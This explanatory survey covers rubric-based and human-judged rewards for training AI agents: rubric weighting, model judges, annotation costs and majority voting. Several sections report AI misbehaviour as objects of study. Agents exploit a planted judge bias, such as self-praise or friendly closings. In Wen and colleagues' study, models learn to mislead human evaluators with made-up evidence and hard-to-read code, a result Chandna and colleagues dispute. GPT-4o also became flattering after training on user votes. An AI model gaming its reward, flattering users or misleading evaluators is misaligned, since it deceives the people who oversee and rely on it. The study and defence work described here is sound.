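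| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about other painkillers (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the drugs interact (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling the person to stop taking warfarin (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 |

Answer B gets the higher reward despite its dangerous advice because it scores well enough on the other criteria. Giving the last criterion a larger weight would correct this case, but any weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others.

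With a single criterion, the weight cancels out and the reward is $c_1$, which is 1 or 0. If a program can check the criterion, as with "the answer matches the known solution" or "the code passes the tests", the rubric becomes a right-or-wrong reward like the one for software agents.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the judge gives each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. Nobody has to choose exact weights because the judge balances the criteria, but it is harder to see why an answer scored badly.

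### Training on medical and scientific rubrics

For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and separately on about 20,000 science questions. Language models rather than experts wrote the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the science ones, working from a reference answer to each question. The reference answers stood in for expert guidance, although experts or stronger language models wrote them, according to the paper.

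One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended first dose is about 150 because it is safer. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and fewer points each for explaining the caution and showing the steps. An answer that argued well for a different first dose would lose 5 points, much as a correct code change can fail a narrow unit test.

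During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o mini judged them. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforces answers that score above their group's average. For comparison, the team trained other copies of the model on three simpler rewards from the same judge: a direct rating from 1 to 10, a rating against the reference answer, and a fixed list of general criteria such as "response is concise".

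The team tested the medical models on *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria from physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. In relative terms, models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than those trained with direct ratings. The advantage over ratings against the reference answer was small but consistent. The fixed list did worse than rubrics written for each question, because general criteria miss what a particular question requires.

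The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, may be more reliable than the one on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a model can't raise its score by sounding convincing. GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers and also supplied the reward in training, so a model that had learned to get high scores from it without giving better answers would have improved on HealthBench too. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench differed from the training criteria, which limits this problem.

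Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Models trained with judges of different sizes scored 0.250 to 0.279 when the judges used rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 when they gave direct ratings. Rubrics helped the smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, the most.

### Physicians' criteria against a model's

Gunjal and colleagues studied whether it matters who writes the criteria. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

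| Method of training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating by the judge | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model could consult reference answers while writing them, and 3.9 points worse when it could not. Rubrics written without references were barely better than rating directly against the reference answer, although the paper calls even this advantage significant. The match between the model's rubrics and the physicians' is fairly convincing, because the test used physicians' criteria and so should have favoured training on physicians' rubrics.

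However, the differences are small enough for chance to matter. Rubrics from o3-mini with reference answers gave a score of 35.9% here but 37.2% in another test with what appears to be the same set-up. That 1.3-point difference is larger than the one between the physicians' rubrics and the model's.

How much the score drops without the references also depends on which model writes the rubrics. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from o3-mini led to 32.4%, and those from three Qwen models to between 31.1% and 32.7%. All these models are now old, and a stronger one might need the references less.

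Expert answers were therefore useful mainly as a source of criteria. Training the model to copy them gave the worst result in the table, while a rubric made from them gave the best. A rubric leaves the model free to write its own answer as long as it includes the necessary content.

The experts' finer decisions seem to matter less than the range of criteria. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model is bad at predicting other models' mistakes, a task that needs someone with experience of the field. The wording of the pitfalls may also have weakened them. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes an answer that does not mention the risks of correcting too fast. The team gave pitfalls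 a positive weight in the weighted sum, so a judge that read this one literally would reward the omission.

### A hundred expert gradings for a search agent

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) gave experts a more direct role. The researchers, working at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite a user's question as a search query. They left the rest of the system, which searches the documents and writes the answer, unchanged.

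Experts graded about 100 pairs of a question and a rewritten query. They scored from 0 to 2 how well the retrieved passages answered the question, and explained why the query had worked or failed. The researchers turned these explanations into one rubric for all questions, with four criteria: the query keeps the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), names the right people, places and dates (0.25), adds specific terms (0.25) and is a clean single line (0.15). A model judge then applied the rubric throughout training to eight queries for each of about 79,000 questions, or about 630,000 queries in total.

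The reward combines the rubric with a score that a program computes from the search results:

$$R=a\,R_{\text{search}}+(1-a)\sum_{c} w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

Here $s_c$ is the judge's mark of 0, 1 or 2 on criterion c, and a is the weight on the search score, with the remaining 1 − a on the rubric score. A query with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 has a rubric score of 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. If its search score is 0.5 and a is 0.7, the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.58. The search score is higher when passages containing the known answer appear near the top of the results, and lower when the query drops important words or is badly formed.

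Bansal and colleagues wanted a graded reward because a right-or-wrong one, like the pass-or-fail scripts for desktop tasks, can't rank attempts that all fail. If each query has a 10% chance of success, all eight in a group fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. They found that a right-or-wrong reward distinguished between queries in 6.5% of groups, compared with 41.4% for the program's graded search score and about 44% for the combined reward. Most of the increase therefore came from the search score rather than the experts' rubric.

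The rubric did improve the queries, however. The test used 9,000 questions and counted how often the top three results contained the answer.

| Query | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| The user's question, unchanged | 71.9% |
| Rewritten by a model with a few examples, without reinforcement learning | 67.9% |
| Rewritten after training on a right-or-wrong reward | 68.0% |
| Rewritten after training on the graded search score | 71.9% |
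| Rewritten after training on the search score and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The paper emphasises a six-point gain over the right-or-wrong reward, but a user would notice a gain of only two points over leaving the question unchanged, which already worked better than most rewriting. The right-or-wrong reward was also at a disadvantage. In the other training runs, the software replaced groups in which every attempt got the same reward, but the researchers turned this off for the right-or-wrong run to expose the problem they were studying.

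The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because only the rubric differs. Each result comes from one run, but the rubric helped by about two points at all three settings of a, and with 9,000 questions the standard error of each figure is only about half a point. The rubric also made the agent less dependent on the details of the program. An agent trained only on the score for the top ten results found the answer in the top three for 69.0% of questions, while agents whose reward included the rubric stayed at about 73.6%.

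The study leaves unclear how much of this gain required experts, because it didn't try criteria from non-experts or from a model. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection on general topics, so a careful reader without financial training could have judged the queries. The study also doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the experts, and it took examples for the judge's prompt from the same 100 gradings it used to check the judge. Two other language models rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755 on average compared with 0.743, on a scale up to 1), but the experts did not grade the trained agent's work.

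The program's part of the reward relied on known answers, which Natural Questions provides. The method is intended for financial work, where someone would have to supply those answers or the reward would have to depend more on the rubric.

### How closely a model grader matches the experts

Two evaluations from OpenAI compare model graders with experts on the same work. Neither trained an agent on the grader's verdicts.

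For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. To test GPT-4.1 as the grader, Arora and colleagues had physicians judge whether answers met criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, then compared their judgments with the model's. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". They scored individual physicians against their colleagues in the same way.

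*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) covers work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing care plans. Professionals from each field chose the better of two pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each one. An automatic grader made the same comparisons.

| | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the grader | Does this answer meet this criterion? | Which piece of work is better? |
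| Grader and experts | Macro F1 of 0.71 | 66% agreement |
| Experts among themselves | GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician in five of seven themes | 71% agreement |

By these measures, a model can replace a typical physician in applying a criterion, and it comes within five points of a professional in choosing between finished pieces of work. But agreement between experts can be a low standard, as with ambiguous recordings of computer use.

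HealthBench tests how well a model applies criteria that physicians have already written. It doesn't test whether the weighted total ranks whole answers as a physician would, and in the warfarin example a judge could get every criterion right and still score the dangerous answer higher. GDPval does test the choice between whole answers, and its grader did slightly worse than the experts. The two scores use different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from weighing one quality against another.

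In both cases, the grader scored work from models that had not been trained to maximize its scores, so neither result shows how well it would withstand reward hacking.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Reward hacking is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality of each answer or which of the judge's preferences the agent has found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and a second added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature. The agent received the total, called the proxy reward, and the researchers also recorded the first judge's score as a reference for quality.

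The experiments tested four biases: favourite words, a blessing or friendly closing phrase, self-praise, and a fixed layout. Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on HealthBench's medical conversations and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions. In six of the eight settings, the agent learned to exploit the bias, and the proxy reward kept rising while the reference score levelled off or fell.

Wang and colleagues defined the start of the hacking as the point where the average gap between the proxy and the reference reached about 0.1 and the feature appeared in at least 15% to 30% of the answers with the highest proxy rewards. They tried several thresholds and used the most frequent result.

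| Bias and task | Start of hacking (training step) | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone, medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Favourite words, medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Favourite words, instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout, instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. At 1 it was equally common in both, and below 1 it was rarer in good answers. Good medical answers already often ended with a friendly phrase, so ordinary training made the phrase more common and the agent soon came across the extra reward. Self-praise was at first more common in bad answers, so training discouraged it for hundreds of steps. This is a plausible account of six runs, though the order isn't perfect.

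Self-praise was harmful despite its late start. On medical conversations, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bias 47.4, and the one trained with the self-praise bias 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the figures were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. In both cases, the model trained with the bias did worse than the untrained model. The damage did not always show on other tests. On Arena-Hard, where a language model chooses between answers, the instruction model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the model trained without it. The researchers suspect that the habits it had learned also made that judge more likely to choose its answers.

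A bonus of 0.5 is large, and real judges have many weaker preferences mixed together, so the experiment shows how hacking develops but not how often it occurs. Reducing the bonus only delayed hacking. When the bonus rewarded favourite words in medical answers, hacking started at step 70 with a bonus of 1, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3.

### Checking the reference score

These results depend on the reference score measuring quality fairly, and that score also came from a language model. To check it, two of the paper's authors rated answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics and instructions as the judge. Their ratings differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 (mean absolute error).

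This gives more confidence in the large separations than in the exact start of hacking, since the bonus could add up to 0.5 but the error is about as large as the gap that marked the start. Averaging over many answers would remove random errors but not a consistent tendency to overrate self-praise, and a mean absolute error can't distinguish the two. The two authors also divided the work, so there is no figure for how much two people would have differed.

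In a separate check, five authors looked for the planted feature in 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. Pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time. This supports the findings about when the features appeared, but not the quality scores.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect hacking from the training record, without access to the reference score or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, suggests what the model may be exploiting, then narrows down when that began. It found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run in which the change was gradual. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run, but it only detects hacking, and Wang and colleagues leave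 repairing the reward to future work.

### Rubrics that are harder to exploit

One remedy is to give the model judge less to decide, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the agent's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. That model can't see the correct value, because it might otherwise report it when the agent had never given it. A model still judges the criteria that need interpretation, but it can't see the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the agent with it.

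Yu and colleagues also prevent minor merits from making up for serious faults. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If the criterion about stopping warfarin were marked as essential, Answer B in the earlier example would get 0 instead of 0.69, and Answer A would still get 0.66.

Replacing a right-or-wrong reward with this method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 with three sets of training data. These gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points reflect both the more detailed criteria and the protections. The team's audits of the judge tested the protections more directly, and found that program checks and hidden answers reduced false positives on failed attempts without making the scoring less accurate. Professional work would benefit less where the important criteria have no definite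 value. A program can check the total in a budget but not whether the budget's assumptions are sensible, and self-praise can influence a judge on that kind of question.

In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a rubric only to interactive web applications that pass basic checks. People supplied knowledge of what an application should do, and a language model helped turn it into criteria. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code gets 0, one that would fail when run gets 0.1, and a working one gets a rubric score between 0.2 and 1, so an agent can't make up for a broken program with an attractive page. When the judge finds a fault, it identifies the lines of code that probably caused it, and training discourages those lines more strongly in applications that score below average.

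Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the pass rate on the MiniAppBench benchmark from about 26.9%, for a model trained only by imitation, to 41.25%. The gain is large, but it measures the effect of the whole training method, not its resistance to hacking. The judge infers an application's behavior from its source code, so code that merely looks correct might pass.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed scores with comparisons. A model judge reads two answers, notes how they differ, and writes criteria for that pair. For each criterion it gives a mark from −2 to 2, depending on which answer is better and by how much, and a program calculates the weighted average. Separate code checks requirements such as length and format. Experts edit the general principles that govern how the judge writes its criteria, instead of writing a rubric for every task. They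 can change these principles after studying the judge's mistakes, without retraining the judge.

Jia and colleagues report better results on four tests of reward models and consistent gains when this system replaced a trained reward model in reinforcement learning. It wasn't replacing an ordinary rubric, so the gains don't show how much comparing answers protects against hacking. The judge writes new criteria for each pair after seeing the answers, which makes them harder for an agent to anticipate but also harder for an expert to check in advance.

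## What human judgement costs and where it errs

A large training run needs far more human judgements than the computer-use run that Sun and colleagues costed. With 128 prompts per step, 16 attempts at each prompt and 1,000 steps, a run would produce about 2 million attempts, forty times as many as theirs. Judging them all at five minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, a year's full-time work for 85 people, and cost $8.5 million at $50 an hour.

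Human judging also slows training. The training algorithm needs the rewards from one step before it can start the next, and each step needs about 170 hours of judging. With 500 raters on duty day and night, judging would take roughly 20 minutes per step and add two weeks to the whole run.

### Minutes per judgement

The time human judgement takes varies with the task, from a few seconds for a pair of Christiano and colleagues' robot clips to about 47 minutes of work for each OSReward recording. Five minutes is a reasonable guess for a short recording.

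Expert review of complicated work takes longer still. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that designs evaluations for AI agents and writes the code to run them. Three engineers with at least three years' experience in machine learning compared its work with a simpler system's in 40 cases. For each case, they studied the agent's source code and recorded runs, read two evaluation plans and two programs, and chose the better on five criteria. Each engineer took 68 minutes per case on average, or about 136 hours in total for all three. They were judging evaluation software rather than an agent's attempts at a task, but a reviewer of a long report or a large code change would have a similar amount to read.

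### What annotators earn

Pay also varies widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026), a Swedish business report, gives rates for several levels of work. Many of these rates come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (2026) relays reporting from The New York Times, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays reporting from Bloomberg.

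| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, the nearest equivalent to crowd work | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average for people who train AI models | $31 | Dagens PS |
| General review, such as checking AI search results | about $50 | Al Bayan |
| Licensed experts in medicine, law and finance | $75–200 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Specialists in condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
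| Specialists in psychiatry | up to $350 | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights lawyers | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

The highest figures come from job advertisements and are not typical. Mercor's average is about $105 an hour according to Al Bayan, though its chief executive has put it at around $125. Some workers report earning as little as €3 an hour, according to Dagens PS. Rates differ even within one field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a December 2026 survey of advertisements by the job board AITraining.jobs, found one platform offering $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance and another offering $24.

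A developer pays more than the annotator earns. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to contractors. At that rate, an hour of work that earns the expert $105 would cost the developer between $150 and $175.

At $105 an hour, a 68-minute comparison costs $119 in pay alone. In 2017, a label for a simulated robot cost less than one cent. Most of the increase comes from the comparison taking about a thousand times as long, since the hourly rate is only about 15 times as high.

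### When an automatic reward pays for itself

An automatic reward costs money to build but saves some on every verdict. If it costs F to build, a human judgement costs h and an automatic one costs a, the two approaches cost the same after

$$n^{*}=\frac{F}{h-a}$$

judgements. Beyond that number the automatic reward is cheaper.

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered estimates of the cost of automatic reward functions from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks. Several of them put the price of a task with its automatic checker at between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software task costs $20,000. A developer that wants exclusive use of a task pays four to five times as much.

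The next table applies the formula to these prices. It assumes that an automatic verdict costs nothing.

| Price of the task and its checker | Break-even against five minutes at $50 an hour ($4.17) | Break-even against 68 minutes at $105 an hour ($119) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 48 judgements | 2 judgements |
| $2,000 | 480 judgements | 17 judgements |
| $20,000 | 4,800 judgements | 168 judgements |

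These counts are slightly too high, because the price includes writing the task, which a developer would also have to do if people judged the work. The agent also needs software to practise in, whoever judges its work, so the cost of that software doesn't belong in F. A copy of a website costs about $20,000 according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

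When expert judgements take an hour, a checker pays for itself almost immediately. When they take five minutes, whether a checker is cheaper depends on how often the run repeats each task. If the run of 2 million attempts draws on 5,000 tasks, each task gets about 410 attempts, which is far beyond the break-even point for a $200 checker but slightly short of it for a $2,000 one. If every prompt in the run is new, there are 128,000 tasks with 16 attempts each. People could judge all 16 attempts at a task for $67, a third of the price of the cheapest checker. The developer may still prefer checkers because they return results immediately and can be reused in later runs.

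A model judge avoids much of this problem because one judge can score every task. Suppose setting up the judge and testing it against human labels costs $100,000, and each verdict costs 8 cents, about what Sun and colleagues' estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 implies. The judge would break even after about 24,000 verdicts, in the twelfth of the run's 1,000 steps.

The formula compares only costs, as if human and automatic verdicts were equally good. A cheap checker that rewards failures can waste more money than it saves. Mechanize, which builds training tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". That work raises F. Human checks during training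 reduce the saving, but if people judge 5% of attempts, it falls only from $4.17 to $3.96 per attempt, which hardly moves the break-even point. Over 2 million attempts, though, those checks would cost about $430,000.

### Random slips and majority votes

Paying for human judgement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, and paying for more of it corrects only some errors. It works best for random slips, such as a lapse of attention or a click on the wrong button. If each of n raters (an odd number) is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

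$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. All three are right in 42% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 42%. Five raters reach 90% and nine reach 95%. Each further gain takes more raters, since going from one to three adds nine percentage points and going from five to nine adds only five.

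A developer can get the result of a three-way vote for less by hiring the third rater only when the first two disagree. If each rater is right 75% of the time, the first two disagree in 37.5% of cases, so the average falls from 3 ratings to about 2.4. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* when they measured how long people take to do office tasks. They hired a third person when the slower of two people took more than 30% longer than the faster.

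Raters' errors are seldom independent. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the errors had been independent, it would have risen to 81%. Part of the shortfall may come from the researchers' own mistakes, because even a perfect majority would disagree with a researcher who was wrong. The rest would come from cases where the raters made the same mistakes or wanted something different from the researchers.

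### Differences of taste

Some disagreements aren't errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Artificial Hivemind* using Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For a selection of responses, they collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, which was either a single response to rate or a pair to choose between.

They measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers,

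$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of raters who gave answer i. It is zero when all 25 agree. With two possible answers, a 24–1 split gives 0.24 and a 13–12 split gives almost 1, the maximum. On Infinity-Chat the average was high when people had to choose between two responses, since both were often good.

More raters would measure such a split more accurately, but they wouldn't remove it. If 52% of people prefer response A, 10,000 raters would almost certainly pick A by majority vote, and 48% of people would still prefer B. Smaller groups can't reliably identify the majority. With 25 raters and an evenly divided population, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so a 15–10 result could easily occur by chance.

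A developer who buys one label per pair, as Stiennon and colleagues mostly did, can't tell a near-even split among annotators from a clear preference. Jiang and colleagues found that language models, reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well on responses where people's preferences differed, even though the responses were of similar overall quality.

High entropy can also come from careless raters, who would split evenly between any two responses. Asking the same people again would help to separate carelessness from differences in taste, because someone with a settled taste should repeat their answer. The similar quality of the responses makes taste the more plausible explanation, but some of the disagreement is probably noise.

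Treating the majority's taste as correct may also make models more alike. When Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The study doesn't show that rewards caused this similarity, and shared training data could also explain it.

### Shared blind spots

Errors that raters share limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose that all raters misjudge the same tenth of attempts, and that they judge the rest independently and are right 83% of the time. Each rater is then right 75% of the time overall, as in the earlier example. A majority of three is right 83% of the time, only one point less than if all errors were independent, and a majority of five is right 87% of the time instead of 90%. However many raters the developer adds, accuracy can't exceed 90%.

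In training, an agent may learn to produce more attempts that fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two kinds of task. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

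People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The verdicts treated as correct came from groups of people with no time limit or, for programs, from a full set of tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Incorrect verdicts overall, before and after training |
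|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' outputs were hardly more often correct after training than before, but people approved them more often. In the first row, evaluators were less accurate after training than a coin toss would have been. Taking a majority vote would have led to more wrong answers being accepted. If each evaluator independently accepted a wrong answer with a probability of 65.1%, a majority of three would accept it 72% of the time, and a majority of five 77%.

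The trained models learned to make up or select evidence for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests and avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the training itself. They examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage, so the rewards could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was correct. The model in training was given only the start of each passage. In 86–88% of cases this didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so honest training would have had little chance of success. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of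 the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, it learned little, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. Wen explained to them that judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help in checking an argument.

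This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It has less effect on the study's findings about the evaluators, who did have the passages and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, so nobody yet knows how convincing a properly trained model's wrong answers would be. They accept that the underlying risk is plausible.

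### More time, expertise, training and pay

More time should help with slips and with blind spots that come from haste. At 250 words a minute, reading one of Wen and colleagues' passages would take about 15 minutes, but the evaluators had only three. The groups that set the correct answers had no time limit, which suggests that people can answer these questions when they have time to read the text. For the price of three raters working three minutes each, a developer could pay one rater to work for nine. Three raters protect well against random slips, but if all three miss the same paragraph for lack of time, one slower reader is likely to do better.

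Developers don't always give annotators enough time to check work carefully. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes a communications expert whose client sharply reduced the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This is one person's account, but such a rule gives annotators a reason to approve anything that looks right at a glance.

Expertise helps when people lack knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will miss the danger no matter how long they study an answer. Expertise helps less when people know enough but check too little. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators were computer science and electronics students with Python experience, and they still accepted far more wrong programs after the model was trained. Expertise also doesn't remove differences in standards, as the verdicts of GDPval's professionals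 and METR's software maintainers showed.

Training can help people judge by similar standards. Zhou, Woo and colleagues gave their three engineers a two-hour session with five practice cases, followed by a calibration round. Agreement was then very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923 overall and 0.700 on the most subjective criterion, whether the code followed its plan. The study had no untrained group, so it's unclear how much the training contributed. Agreeing was also easier than it would have been in close cases, because one system was much better than the other and the engineers preferred it in 79.5% of their judgements.

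Training can also raise agreement among raters without removing differences of taste. If the instructions say that completeness matters more than brevity, trained raters will agree more often, but some users will still prefer brevity. Poor instructions can even make raters miss the same problem, as happened with the crowd workers who taught a simulated walker to run.

Paying annotators for quality can increase their effort, but only if someone can recognise quality. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect verdict, but the trained models still misled them. Paying more for correct verdicts requires a known answer, which open-ended tasks don't have. Paying annotators to agree with the majority would penalise honest differences of taste and reward any mistake the majority makes.

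Badly designed bonuses can also distort what annotators report. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators judging programs received $9 for a right answer given with full confidence, $4 for one given with 75% confidence, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A wrong answer earned $1 with full confidence and $2 with 75%. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would therefore earn an average of $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from saying they were unsure, and they warn against reading the confidence scores as probabilities. Their evidence that people became confidently wrong is therefore weaker than their evidence that people were wrong more often.

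Zhou, Zhao and colleagues instead paid daily bonuses to the people carrying out their office tasks. The best quarter earned 1.5 times the base salary, and the next quarter 1.25 times. An expert checked every piece of work, and anyone who had to revise theirs got no points for that task. This scheme rewards speed without rewarding careless work, but it requires an expert to check everything. The study had no group on ordinary pay, so we can't tell how much the bonuses helped.

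Annotators are hard to supervise even when they are paid well. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wondered how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". If contractors do use LLMs, the developer pays human rates for labels that a model produced, and annotators who consult the same model will share its mistakes.

### Hired annotators and users' votes

Users' judgements cost almost nothing, and users know what they wanted. But they don't follow instructions, and they may vote for a reply that pleases them over one that is correct. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automatic evaluations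 and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

More votes would not have prevented this, because many users like agreeable replies. A hired annotator reading somebody else's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery and can be told to mark it down. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the votes.

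Chandna and colleagues similarly say that training on users' feedback has already made some released systems mislead people, but they doubt that standard training on annotators' feedback does so to the extent Wen and colleagues reported. Wen and colleagues' study included both kinds of feedback. People accepted 24.1 percentage points more of the wrong answers after the system was trained with a reward model that had learned from evaluators with instructions, and 23.5 points more after training with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena users' votes. Using hired evaluators therefore gave no visible protection, but this was not a fair test of either reward model because neither had access to the passage.

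## When an automatic reward can be trusted

Whether an automatic reward is good enough for training depends on how often it errs and on whether the agent can influence the errors. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, a the false positive rate (the share of failures the checker rewards) and b the false negative rate (the share of successes it rejects). If an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one 0, successes contribute (1 − b)p to the average reward and failures contribute a(1 − p), so

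$$\mathbb{E}[r]=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

Suppose an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to a fraction a of failures and withholds it from a fraction b of successes. With a = 5% and b = 20%, an agent with success rate p earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.75p. Raising its success rate from 10% to 20% raises its average reward from 0.125 to 0.2, which is three quarters of the increase an error-free checker would give. These errors slow learning, but the agent still earns more by succeeding. If a + b equals 1, successes and failures earn the same on average and the agent has nothing to learn from, and if a + b is greater than 1, failures earn more than successes.

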